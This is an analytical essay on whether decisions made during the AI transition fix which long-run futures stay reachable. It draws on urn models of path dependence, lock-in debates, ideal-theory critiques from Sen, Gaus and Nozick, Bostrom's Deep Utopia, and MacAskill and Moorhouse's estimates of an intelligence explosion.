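# Whether the path through the AI transition determines which end states remain reachable

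## What it means for a path to decide which futures remain possible

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from assisting people to doing most of the work, research and administration that people do now. An end state is a lasting condition of society after that period, such as widely shared abundance or rule by one group. Many people have described end states they want, and some of them treat how to reach those states as a separate question for later. Others argue that hasty decisions during the transition will determine which end states remain reachable.

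Two societies some decades from now could be equally rich and have the same machines doing nearly all the work, with the same incomes, diets, working hours and life expectancy. In the first, governments, firms and the public bargained during the transition over who would control the machines, and each party kept enough control to block the others. In the second, a small group used its control of the machines to take over the state, and people live as well as in the first for as long as that group chooses to share the proceeds generously.

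The pair helps separate three claims that are easy to confuse: that people can describe an end state without its history, that they can value it without its history, and that many routes lead to it.

The statistician's table fits both societies, but it doesn't show who could end the payments tomorrow. That is also a fact about the present, though a picture of abundance can easily leave it out.

Valuing an end state without its history is more contentious. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that we cannot judge a distribution of property without knowing how it came about. Essential Scholars (2023) gives the example of Smith stealing Brown's car and giving it to Jones. On Nozick's view, Jones is not entitled to the car, however fair the resulting distribution of cars may look. Nozick called principles based only on the current distribution "end-state principles", and he counted utilitarianism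 among them. By his standard, the society that began with a seizure of power is flawed however wealthy it becomes, at least until someone rights the original wrong. A utilitarian who expected both societies to have the same future would rate them equally.

The claim about routes is about cause and effect. An end state is reachable if some feasible sequence of decisions from the present position still leads to it. Could the ruling group in the second society give its power away and so end up where the first society is? Could the first society have got there if the seizure had come before the bargaining? The dispute about the AI transition is mainly about questions like these. A utilitarian and a follower of Nozick might agree on which futures are still reachable, while two utilitarians with the same ideal society in mind might disagree about whether next year's decisions could make it unreachable.

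### Two urns

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order and content of earlier events, not only on underlying conditions. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is an often-used example. The engineer George Stephenson took a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways he knew near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use it, according to Puffert's *Path Dependence*. Most engineers have favoured a broader gauge, but a new line benefits from matching the track it connects to, so Stephenson's gauge has persisted.

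The Pólya urn is a simple model of how this works, and Pierson (2000) used it in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* to explain the idea to political scientists. A very large urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. You draw one at random, put it back along with another ball of the same colour, and repeat.

Suppose the urn holds *r* red balls out of *n*. The chance of adding a red ball next is *r/n*, so the expected red share after the draw is (*r* + *r/n*)/(*n* + 1), which equals *r/n*. The best forecast of the final red share is therefore always the present share. That forecast starts at 1/2, and the first draw moves it to 2/3 if red or 1/3 if blue. Drawing red instead of blue makes a difference of 1/3 on the first draw, but only 1/1,002 on the thousandth, before which the urn holds 1,001 balls.

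The range of likely results narrows too. Before the first draw, every final red share is equally likely. If 700 of the first 1,000 draws come up red, the final share has about a 95% chance of falling between 67% and 73%.

The other model looks almost the same but behaves in the opposite way. The physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised it in 1907 to illustrate how gases settle into equilibrium. In the version in *Towards Swarm Calculus* (2012), whoever draws a ball replaces it with one of the other colour, so the total stays fixed. If 75 of 100 balls are red, the next draw has a three in four chance of removing a red ball and a one in four chance of adding one. On average, the red count falls by half a ball, which reduces the surplus over an even split from 25 to 24.5, or by 2%.

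That 2% holds for any starting point. *The role of the number of degrees of freedom and chaos in macroscopic irreversibility* (Cerino, Cecconi and colleagues, 2015) gives the general rule that, with *N* balls, the average imbalance is multiplied by (1 − 2/*N*) at each draw. For 100 balls, that means multiplying by 0.98 each time, which leaves about 0.018 of the original imbalance after 200 draws. An urn that starts entirely red, with 50 more red balls than an even split, then has an expected surplus of less than one ball. The count still varies randomly by about five balls either way, so anyone who looked into the urn at that stage would have little idea which colour it began with.

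History does have an effect in the Ehrenfest urn, since every draw changes the odds of the next. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) distinguishes processes in which history affects particular outcomes from those in which it affects the long run. One of his illustrations is the westward expansion of the United States. Which regions filled up in 1852 depended on where people had gone in the previous three years, but settlers would probably have eventually got from Ohio to California with or without a gold strike.

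Page also uses the Ergodic Theorem to explain when history matters in the long run. If a process has a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some way, however unlikely, to get from each state to every other, then its long-run distribution of outcomes is the same wherever it starts. The Ehrenfest urn meets these conditions, but the Pólya urn doesn't, because it keeps growing and so has no finite set of states. Anyone who claims that early decisions about AI will matter permanently therefore has to say which condition fails, whether because the rules change along the way, the space of possibilities is too large, or some states can't be reached from others.

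Page warns that it is harder than it sounds to show that no path exists, as the Ehrenfest urn illustrates. An urn of 100 balls that starts all red will eventually be all red again, after about 10<sup>30</sup> draws on average. The definition of "reachable" therefore includes the word "feasible". If a conceivable series of accidents could still bring about a future, but only over a period longer than anyone will live, that future is not reachable in a sense that helps people make decisions.

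Pierson uses the Pólya urn to show that sequence is crucial. Page replies that order makes no difference in it, because three red draws and one blue leave the same urn whichever came first. Both are right about the arithmetic. Early draws have more influence because they change the odds of all the later ones, but the resulting urn depends only on the totals. The urn therefore illustrates the half of the definition of path dependence that concerns content, not order. Among real institutions, order can matter separately. *When Order Affects Performance* (Bednar and Page, 2018) models one reason, that people carry over behaviour learned under older institutions into new ones. As a hypothetical example, a duty to let outsiders inspect military AI might work quite differently if it came before the systems entered service than if it came after.

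### Lock-in, and why MacAskill prefers another term

Much of the argument about AI uses the stronger word "lock-in". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the AI transition. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do.) They define a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then, and a much smaller set of possibilities has a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction qualifies. Many independent groups leaving for space in different directions would also qualify if this made global coordination permanently infeasible.

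The definition is deliberately about probabilities. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues object that "impossible" depends on whose abilities one has in mind, which is hard to specify for beings whose makers designed them to dislike certain changes. They admit that their own wording does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current opinions from a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind.

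The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, and then explains in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) why he would rather not rely on the word. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can escape. In some of the cases that worry him most, the people in power could perfectly well change course and simply never will. The generous rulers in the imagined second society might be like that. (The same point bears on reachability: a sequence of decisions is hardly feasible if it includes a step that no one able to take it will ever take.)

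MacAskill also thinks it doesn't help to define lock-in as any state that very probably lasts, a kind of definition that *What is lock-in* quotes from Stafforini and Vandermerwe. He objects that a loose reading of "lasts" includes too much, while a strict one excludes a society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust. The definition also misses turning points after which much still changes. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in all or nearly all domains), its form of government might change many times, but which country dominated could still affect the very long run.

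MacAskill uses the term "persistent path-dependence" for an effect that meets three conditions. It could easily not have occurred, it is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it changes what one should predict about the value of the future, even the distant future. The term doesn't imply that any future is abruptly closed off. MacAskill says there is no bright line between a lock-in event and other path dependence, since "notable" uncertainty and "significant" reduction are matters of degree. The Pólya urn has no such line either, because nobody could identify the draw that settled its final share.

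His rough estimate is that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. The first draw from the Pólya urn happens to reduce the variance of the final red share by exactly a third, from 1/12 to 1/18. That is a large reduction for one draw, but after a first red ball there is still a one-in-four chance that blue ends up in the majority.

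### Which urn the transition resembles

Some parts of the AI transition look like the Pólya urn, in which early gains make later gains more likely. MacAskill argues that in an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI doing AI research, even a small lead for one country or alliance could soon grow into a decisive advantage.

History so far looks more like the Ehrenfest urn. Regimes and ideologies have come and gone, and victories provoke opposition. Page suggests that when supporters of markets win a political fight, supporters of bureaucratic solutions may muster greater forces for the next one. MacAskill accepts that civilisation has been in constant flux but doubts that this tells us much about the future, because a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot. Perhaps society has followed something like the Ehrenfest rule until now and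 advanced AI would change the rule, for instance by letting rulers build institutions that neither age nor drift. Urn models can't settle whether this is true, because it depends on technology and politics. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, identifies lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case, and in *Weak point in “most important century”* he describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

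Both models also leave out people's ability to plan ahead. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis raised this objection to theories of path dependence in markets. They argued that if people can see that one outcome would be worse and have ways to coordinate, they have every incentive to avoid it. Puffert answers that foresight tends to be poor in the cases that matter, where a product is new and the market untested, and that a choice can become entrenched before anyone knows what the alternatives would have yielded. Advanced AI is very new and untested, which favours Puffert's argument, but governments and companies have had warning.

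If the Pólya urn is the better model, it matters how many draws have already been made. As of December 2026, the transition has begun but is far from complete. AI agents carry out whole pieces of skilled work, especially in software and mathematics, and do part of the research that leads to their successors. No system yet does nearly all the cognitive work that people can do, and people still decide on budgets, laws and wars. In August 2025 MacAskill cited forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100, and progress since then gives no reason to push those dates back. Alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend, was unsolved when Finnveden and colleagues wrote in October 2023, and it still is.

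People disagree about what follows from this. Some hold that society can first settle on a description of a good end state and then work out the route. Others think that rushed decisions during the transition will lock in who holds power and which institutions exist, and so determine the outcome. Some worry more narrowly that whoever gains decisive power first will decide everything else. Sceptics reply that the effects of early choices fade, or that different routes lead to much the same outcome. MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", his term for a halfway stage from which society would have a good chance of reaching one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. These groups disagree about whether people can correct their mistakes, how long founding arrangements last, and whether a shared picture of the destination can itself change the route.

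## The view that the destination can be described first

People who want to describe a good end state before discussing the route argue that nobody can tell a step forward from a step back without some idea of where they are trying to go. Cave (2026), who studies the future of intelligence at Cambridge, applies this argument to AI in *Principles for a New Utopianism*. Cave thinks that averting an apocalypse isn't enough, and that if AGI is going to transform society, people must decide which transformations they want.

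The modest version of this view is that people should describe the destination first and then work out a strategy. The strong version is that a good description is enough, because the route will need little planning once everyone knows what they want. Few people would defend the strong version explicitly, but anyone who goes straight from describing abundance to demanding faster AI development seems to rely on it.

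### Reasoning backwards from a good outcome

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, MacAskill describes two ways to identify the problems the AI transition will bring. One is to model what happens once AI matches people at some crucial tasks. The other is to picture a society after AGI that one feels really good about, then ask how people could miss out on it. Starting from the good society can reveal problems that a forecast might miss because nothing visibly goes wrong along the way. For example, a country could grow richer every year of the transition and its citizens could still end up with no way to remove their government.

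Decision theorists call the formal version of this backward induction. You list the possible end points, give each a value, and work back to the present, choosing the branch with the higher total at each fork. Suppose a government can buy the AI that will run its administration from one supplier or from several. Choosing a single supplier saves more money immediately, so that step is worth 3 points, compared with 1 for choosing several. The single supplier leads to a comfortable society that depends on it, an outcome worth 10 points. Several suppliers lead to an equally comfortable society whose citizens can still replace whoever runs things, an outcome worth 20. A government that looks only at the next step will choose the single supplier, while one that works backwards will compare 3 + 10 = 13 with 1 + 20 = 21 and choose several.

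The calculation can't start without the 10 and the 20, and I know of no better argument for the modest version than this.

The same calculation counts against the strong version, because the government also has to know which end state each choice leads to. Someone with a perfect ranking of end states but no idea how they come about couldn't choose between the suppliers.

Wehner (2025), in *Envision paradise in the face of catastrophe*, gives some less formal reasons for describing the destination first. People who think only about preventing extinction might build today's imperfect values permanently into an AI, so that humanity survives but makes no further moral progress. Picturing a good future can also show people what they care about. When Wehner imagined AI doing all the work, he liked the idea at first, then noticed that he wanted to contribute something himself. He also found it easier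 to think of solutions after changing his goal from "stop AI power concentration" to "build abundant access to AI". Achieving the second goal would not guarantee the first, however, since everyone might have an excellent AI assistant while a handful of people control the data centres and the army.

### What Bostrom sets aside, and why

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about how AI could go wrong. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposes instead that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth and technology it brings. In this world, human labour is obsolete and people can alter human nature as they please. Bostrom asks what they would then live for.

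In *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Bostrom says that his book "brackets" three practical difficulties. The first is alignment. The second is governance, because people could use even perfectly aligned AI for war and oppression. The third is the ethics of digital minds, because some AI systems may be conscious or have other attributes that give them moral status, and the future ought to go well for them too. He sets these aside to ask what comes afterwards. He thinks somebody should probably ask that at some point, though most effort should go into getting there without destroying ourselves first. So he doesn't hold the strong version of the view or insist that description come first.

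Bostrom has other reasons for asking now. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, finds two in the book's opening pages. The first is that civilisation seems to be approaching a critical juncture, a short period in which choices have unusually large and lasting effects on institutions, and should prepare for it. The second is that extreme scenarios can work as a "philosophical particle accelerator" that separates values which ordinary life mixes together. In the podcast, Bostrom adds a "secret purpose". If things go well, some group in an AI lab, a government or a worldwide deliberation will have to decide what kind of future it wants, and he would like its members to have read something beforehand so that they don't settle on the first idea that occurs to them.

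The book makes a lot of progress on these terms. Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines have taken people's jobs, from deep redundancy, in which most other effort is pointless too. For example, tiny robots could exercise your body while you sleep, and an AI could edit a new skill into your brain without study. For shallow redundancy, he proposes a culture of leisure that teaches people to enjoy the arts, sport, nature and conversation. Deep redundancy is harder to solve. AI could design challenges for people, which he calls "artificial purpose", but some would feel that these don't count. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value, and nobody could do that if machines did everything better. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists. People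 can debate this today, and the right answer doesn't depend on which country or company builds superintelligence first.

Digital minds are different, because whether an AI worker can suffer, and what people owe it if it can, are partly questions about value. A solved world in which the machines doing all the work are miserable isn't a good end state, however well the humans live. Bostrom therefore brackets part of the description of the destination along with the problems of the route.

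Hammerton complains that Bostrom suggests intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. This omission matters for anyone who hopes to use the book for strategy. In the supplier example, it would be like describing both societies in detail without writing down the 10 and the 20.

The bracket also hides how much the good outcome depends on politics. In a 2026 interview, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, the interviewer objects that the United States is already very rich and still denies services to the poor. Bostrom concedes that the worry may be right. He says the book postulates that everything goes extremely well, and that everybody gets a share if people do a reasonably good job on governance. This is a fair reply from someone who holds the modest version, but it gives no reason to expect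 governance to go reasonably well.

A prediction by the economist John Maynard Keynes provides a historical case against the strong version. Almost a century ago, he predicted that within 100 years people would be four to eight times richer and would scarcely need to work. Rich countries did grow about that much, but Bostrom roughly guesses in the podcast that people work perhaps 25% less. Most of the gain went into consumption, including positional goods, which one party can gain only if another loses them. Growth can't make such goods available to everyone, since only one billionaire can own the longest yacht in the world. Keynes was about right about the material conditions of his utopia, but people used them to live quite differently from how he had expected.

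### Sen's mountains

Political philosophers have had a similar argument since John Rawls published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. Rawls began with what he called ideal theory, the study of what principles would govern a perfectly just society if nearly everyone complied with them and conditions were favourable. He thought this provided the only systematic basis for non-ideal theory, which deals with the injustices people actually face. Valentini, in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, points out that these labels cover three contrasts: full versus partial compliance, utopian versus realistic theory, and theories of the end state versus theories of the transition. The AI dispute is mostly about the third, though Bostrom's assumption of good governance also comes close to assuming full compliance.

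The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that knowing the best state is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two available ones. Wiens, in *An Internal Problem for Ideal Theory*, counts this among the main charges against putting ideal theory first. Knowing the best state isn't necessary because the two can be compared directly. In Sen's example, you can find out whether Kilimanjaro is higher than Mount McKinley by measuring both, and it doesn't help to know that Everest is higher than either. It isn't sufficient because knowing which of five options is best still leaves 24 possible orders for the other four.

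Ranking the other options by how closely they resemble the best one can put them in the wrong order. Sen points out that somebody who likes red wine best may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is closer to red. Similarly, an ideal society might have no inspectors of AI systems, because nobody in it would misuse the systems. But a government that dismissed its inspectors today would probably make its country worse, even though the country would look more like the ideal.

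People can also fight injustice without a theory of it. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) describes the life of the economist Mahbub ul Haq as a long battle against injustice. Haq argued for drastic cuts in military spending in South Asia but never theorised about justice.

Some comparisons are harder than Haq's. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) describes two welfare states. The first has low taxes on earnings, little security and many exploitative jobs. The second has higher taxes, a decent minimum wage and proper benefits, so it has few working poor but more long-term unemployed. The essay argues that comparisons this complex are a reason to keep a theory of the ideal. But this comparison clearly requires a way of weighing secure work against the chance of any work. Once people have the weights, they can score both countries directly. Thinking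 about an ideal society may help them find the weights, but so may thinking about a dystopia or a real society, such as Sweden in 1970.

Valentini replies on Rawls's behalf that Sen misdescribes Rawls's project. The reply has some merit, since Rawls was looking for principles, and a principle such as giving priority to the worst off can rank imperfect societies, while a picture of the perfect society's institutions can't. For the AI transition, this favours describing what makes a future good over describing daily life in it.

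Sen's objection defeats the strong version, because almost every real choice is between options that fall short of the best. Against the modest version, it shows only that many decisions, such as whether to oppose an AI-assisted coup, can be made without first describing the destination.

### Foothills and distant peaks

Sen's comparison leaves out what happens after the choice. The philosopher John Simmons defended the ideal as a long-run target in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). He argued that for someone trying to reach the highest peak, which of two foothills is higher matters less than which one is on the way. Suppose a country would do best with both generous welfare and open borders. Some theorists worry that opening the borders first would erode support for the welfare state, so that the country could never have both. A government that compared only the next two available reforms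 might choose the better one and lose the chance to combine them.

This defence depends on whether the transition is path dependent. If the effects of early steps fade, as in the Ehrenfest urn, a country that makes an improvement leading away from the best outcome can later reverse it. If early steps change the odds of all later ones, as in the Pólya urn, the country may be stuck. People who think the transition will fix which futures remain reachable therefore have more reason than most to want some description of the destination.

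Gerald Gaus, a political philosopher, accepted much of this in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) but asked whether anyone could know where the highest peak is. On a landscape with one smooth summit, like Mount Fuji, people need no ideal because they will reach the top by always going uphill. An ideal is useful only on rugged ground with many peaks, but the more rugged the ground, the less people can learn about one place from the next. People know their own neighbourhood, the societies much like theirs, far better than distant ideals. So they often face what Gaus called the Choice, between a fairly certain improvement nearby and a very uncertain optimum in another direction.

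In the supplier example, suppose the single supplier gives 13 points for certain, while the plan with several suppliers succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise ends in a muddle worth 4. The plan's expected total is 1 + 20*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 5 + 16*p*, which is more than 13 only if *p* is above one half. If success depends on later decisions that each have a 90% chance of going right, the plan is worth trying with six decisions (a 53% chance that all go right) but not with seven (48%).

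If the government can still switch to a single supplier after a failure and end up with the society worth 10, the expected total rises to 11 + 10*p. The plan then needs only a 20% chance of success to be worth trying, and it can include as many as fifteen such decisions. Gaus's objection and Simmons's case for having a target are both strongest when mistakes are permanent, because it is then more important to know the destination and more dangerous to be wrong about it.

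Pursuing nearby improvements may also be less safe than Gaus supposed. He could assume that next year's society would resemble this year's, so people would know what they were choosing. Rapid AI progress weakens that assumption, because a familiar institution may behave in unfamiliar ways once AI does most of its work. Distant ideals are no easier to know, but nearby improvements lose some of their advantage over them.

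Gaus's objection damages the strong version about as much as Sen's does. The modest version can accommodate it if people treat their description of the destination as tentative and give it little weight against large, certain gains. But the description can't be too tentative. Karl Popper thought it futile to move towards an aim that people expect to revise on the way, because the steps already taken may lead away from the new aim.

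### If the route is part of the destination

Sen and Gaus both treat an end state as something people could evaluate if they knew enough about it. Nozick denied this for justice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he replaced end-state principles with historical ones. Under these principles, a distribution is just if people first acquired their holdings fairly and then transferred them voluntarily, or if someone has since corrected any breach of these rules.

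Nozick's best-known argument starts from whatever distribution you think is ideal. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. The distribution no longer matches the ideal, yet everyone was entitled to the money and chose to spend it. To preserve the ideal distribution, the state would have to keep forbidding such payments or keep taking the money back. Similarly, if a society divides the income from AI equally on the first of January, the shares will be unequal by December because some people will have given much of theirs to a singer or a church.

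If Nozick is right, the strong version fails even for someone who knows every fact about the end state at a given moment, because those facts don't include whether it is just. The modest version can avoid this problem by including the history in the description, so that "widely shared abundance" becomes "widely shared abundance that nobody obtained by theft or force". Backward induction can handle such descriptions because each end point of a decision tree has exactly one path leading to it. One can therefore score the same material outcome at 20 after a fair bargain and at 5 after a coup, but can't give both the same score just because the incomes match.

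This means people have to decide which steps along the route are permissible before they can say which destinations are good. It needn't rule out utopias altogether. Nozick ended his own book with one, a framework in which people are free to found, join and leave many kinds of communities.

One can also reject his theory of property and still accept some of his point. A utilitarian who doesn't care about history for its own sake should still want to know whether the rulers of an abundant society seized power, since people who seized it once may do so again.

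### When the description has to be ready

A different objection is that describing the good future is harmless but makes no difference yet. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how hard to achieve is eutopia* doubts that answers to such questions would change what anyone working on AI should do now. In the commenter's view, most answers call for the same work, which is to solve alignment and ensure that well-intentioned people control the resulting AGI, and a long period of reflection can then settle the rest.

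The objection is sound as long as different good futures require the same steps. If every end state worth having requires aligned AI, people can work on alignment without choosing among those end states. A description starts to matter at the first choice that keeps some good futures reachable and rules out others. Deciding who should command AGI may already be such a choice, because a person who values self-government and one who values only welfare could disagree about whether a benevolent ruler is acceptable. Deciding how to treat digital minds could be another. If firms create billions of AI workers before anyone has decided what people owe them, whole industries will have a stake in one answer.

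MacAskill takes a middle position in the 80,000 Hours interview. He thinks people can leave many problems to aligned superintelligence, but not all. People need some description of the destination before they make the choices that depend on it. The description must be detailed enough to distinguish the paths those choices open, but it can leave out much else. Even that may be hard to provide. MacAskill says as a moral philosopher he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AIs would look like, which helps explain why he would rather aim for viatopia than any particular end state.

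## The view that rushed decisions will fix the outcome

Such questions would be easier to leave open if people had several generations to answer them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that they probably won't have that long. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of new technology to arrive within a decade once AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. New weapons, new kinds of minds and new ways to hold on to power would then force people to make a series of hard-to-reverse decisions, with far less time for each than in the past. The paper calls the developments that force such decisions grand challenges.

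### A century in a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI research effort, measured by the number of remote human researchers who could contribute as much, was growing at least 25-fold a year. More capable and efficient models accounted for a tenfold increase, and extra hardware for running them accounted for another 2.5-fold. While AI contributes very little, even growth that fast barely changes the total. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity, the total starts to grow at roughly AI's rate.

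More researchers don't produce proportionally more technology, so MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation from growth economics that allows for two kinds of diminishing returns:

*g* = *α* × *S*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

*A* is the level of technology, meaning how much an economy can produce from given amounts of labour and capital, and *g* is the yearly growth rate of *A*. *S* is research effort, and *α* is a constant that fits the equation to past growth. The exponent λ is 0.75 to account for researchers duplicating each other's work ("stepping on toes"), so ten times as many researchers make progress only 5.6 times as fast. The exponent β is 2.4 to account for people finding the easy ideas first ("fishing out"). Each time the level of technology doubles, the same research effort yields growth only about a fifth as fast.

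If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology can grow steadily at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, or 1.25% a year. To fit a century of that growth into a decade, technology has to grow ten times as fast. Jumping to that rate at once takes 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or about 21.5, times as much research effort. Effort must then grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because researchers use up the easy ideas ten times as fast. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620 times (21.5 × 29).

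That figure is rough. If effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it must double about once a year, or grow about 1,000-fold over the decade. Solving the equation exactly gives about 2,700-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case provides far more than this. It assumes that the largest training runs have stopped growing by the time AI reaches parity, and that AI doesn't set off a feedback loop by improving its own software. Each year, algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient and the amount of hardware for running AI doubles. Research effort then grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. They calculate that technology would advance about 50-fold, or over 300 years' worth at the normal rate. (The exact solution is about 33-fold, or 280 years.) Because of the two exponents, thousands of times the effort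 needed for a century of progress yields only about three centuries' worth.

Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run them. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by replacing *S* with *C*<sup>0.7</sup>*P*<sup>0.3</sup>, where *C* is cognitive labour and *P* is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 is roughly labour's share of spending on research and development. If *P* doesn't grow, a tenfold speed-up needs 3.7 times as much cognitive labour at the start as it did under the original formula, and that labour then has to grow 43% faster. To be cautious, they round 3.7 up to 10, which raises the total requirement from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. The conservative case still supplies a thousand times that much. With this correction and no new laboratories, it yields about 170 years of progress in the decade.

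But in this form of the equation, extra thinking can make up for missing laboratories without limit. That can't be right, because some trials take two years however well they are designed. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort, because researchers eventually have little left to do but wait for results. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast. Effort reaches that level only at the end of the decade, so the average speed-up over the ten years would be about sevenfold, even if new ideas did not get harder to find. They admit that the case "no longer seems clear" on this model, though they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

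### The last century at ten times the speed

To show what such a decade might be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years ending in 1935. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima about three months later. The Second World War lasts seven months, and the Cuban Missile Crisis 31 hours. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

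MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people's thinking, arguing and learning to speed up much less than technology does. If both sped up tenfold, history would take the same course in less time. They compare the mismatch to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held its advisory meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give 15 days' public notice. At ten times the pace, most of a year's developments would happen during a month's delay.

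Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over Cuba, wrote that if the Americans had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's judgement of one crisis, but it suggests that haste can change what people decide.

A rushed decision doesn't necessarily fix the outcome. In the Ehrenfest urn, the effect of a bad draw fades at the same rate whether somebody made it in haste or after long thought. A hasty decision does lasting damage if it's one of the early draws from something like a Pólya urn, or if nobody can undo it. Arkhipov's captain couldn't have called back a torpedo, but a government that hurriedly wrote a poor AI safety rule might correct it the following year.

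### Which decisions can wait

The grand challenges in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* include opportunities that people might waste as well as dangers:

- AI systems that take control from people.
- Highly destructive weapons, such as engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones and much larger nuclear arsenals.
- Technology that concentrates power in one country, company or person.
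- Technology that lets a group preserve its values indefinitely, such as AI officials whose loyalty never wavers.
- Rules for AI agents, and the rights and welfare of digital minds.
- Ownership of resources in space.
- Competition that rewards whoever takes the least care.
- AI that spreads falsehoods persuasively, or leaves people so suspicious that they ignore good arguments.
- Wealth great enough to make everyone rich, if people share it.
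- Developments that nobody has thought of yet.

The objection that people need only solve alignment now and can leave the rest until later also applies to this list. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept it for some challenges. In their view, people can leave a challenge until they have better advice, unless it will arrive before superintelligence can help with it or good ways of handling it will disappear before then.

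They think preparing for nanotechnology can mostly wait, because machines that assemble objects atom by atom will probably arrive late in the explosion, when AI can do far more to prepare than anyone can today. They would still like a few people to study the subject, in case it affects the other challenges.

If the United States and China are to agree to share power after the race to superintelligence, they must do so before either has won. Suppose one country has an 80% chance of winning and the other has 20%, and each values a share *x* of world power at √*x*, so each additional gain in its share matters less. Without a deal, the winner takes all the power, so the first country's prospects are worth 0.8 and the second's 0.2. A guaranteed split of 80% to 20% raises these to 0.89 and 0.45, so both should want it. Once the first country has won, however, honouring the deal is worth 0.89 to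 it and ignoring the deal is worth 1, and a superintelligence that works for the winner can't be counted on to reopen the negotiation.

This explains why the parties must make the deal early, but it doesn't show that they would be able to keep it in force. The winner would have the same reason to break an old agreement as to refuse a new one. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that credible commitments are very hard to make, though they hope AI could help countries verify and enforce them.

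People can sometimes gain time to make a decision by agreeing not to act yet. A ban on sending probes beyond the Solar System, for example, would let people consult superintelligence about who should own other stars before somebody claims them. Even then, it matters who receives the advice. Elected officials and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so whoever holds them when superintelligence arrives may make the postponed decisions.

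### Where experiments set the pace

AI can propose a drug in an afternoon, but finding out whether it works still requires testing it on patients for months. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that slow fields need not hold back overall progress, because advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to a century's worth. They also expect AI to mine old data, design much better experiments and eventually run them with robots. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) likewise argues that AI can use past results to improve the next experiment, even where physical work limits the pace.

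The point about averages is weaker than it looks because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in another footnote, a field that becomes far more productive can shrink as a share of the economy. If theorems became a thousand times cheaper, people wouldn't want a thousand times as many, and spending would shift towards whatever was still slow to produce.

The evidence from 2026 so far fits the objection fairly well. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues studied 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed 637 British and American scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, equivalent to about a fifth more time in a 40-hour week. They also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and spending a lot of time checking AI's output. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that such backlogs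 will grow, because AI makes ideas easy to produce while the cost of testing them will fall little without major investment in laboratories.

The share of work that AI can't speed up limits the overall gain. If experiments take half of a project's time and nothing can replace them, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the speed. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if experiments take no more than a tenth of the project's time.

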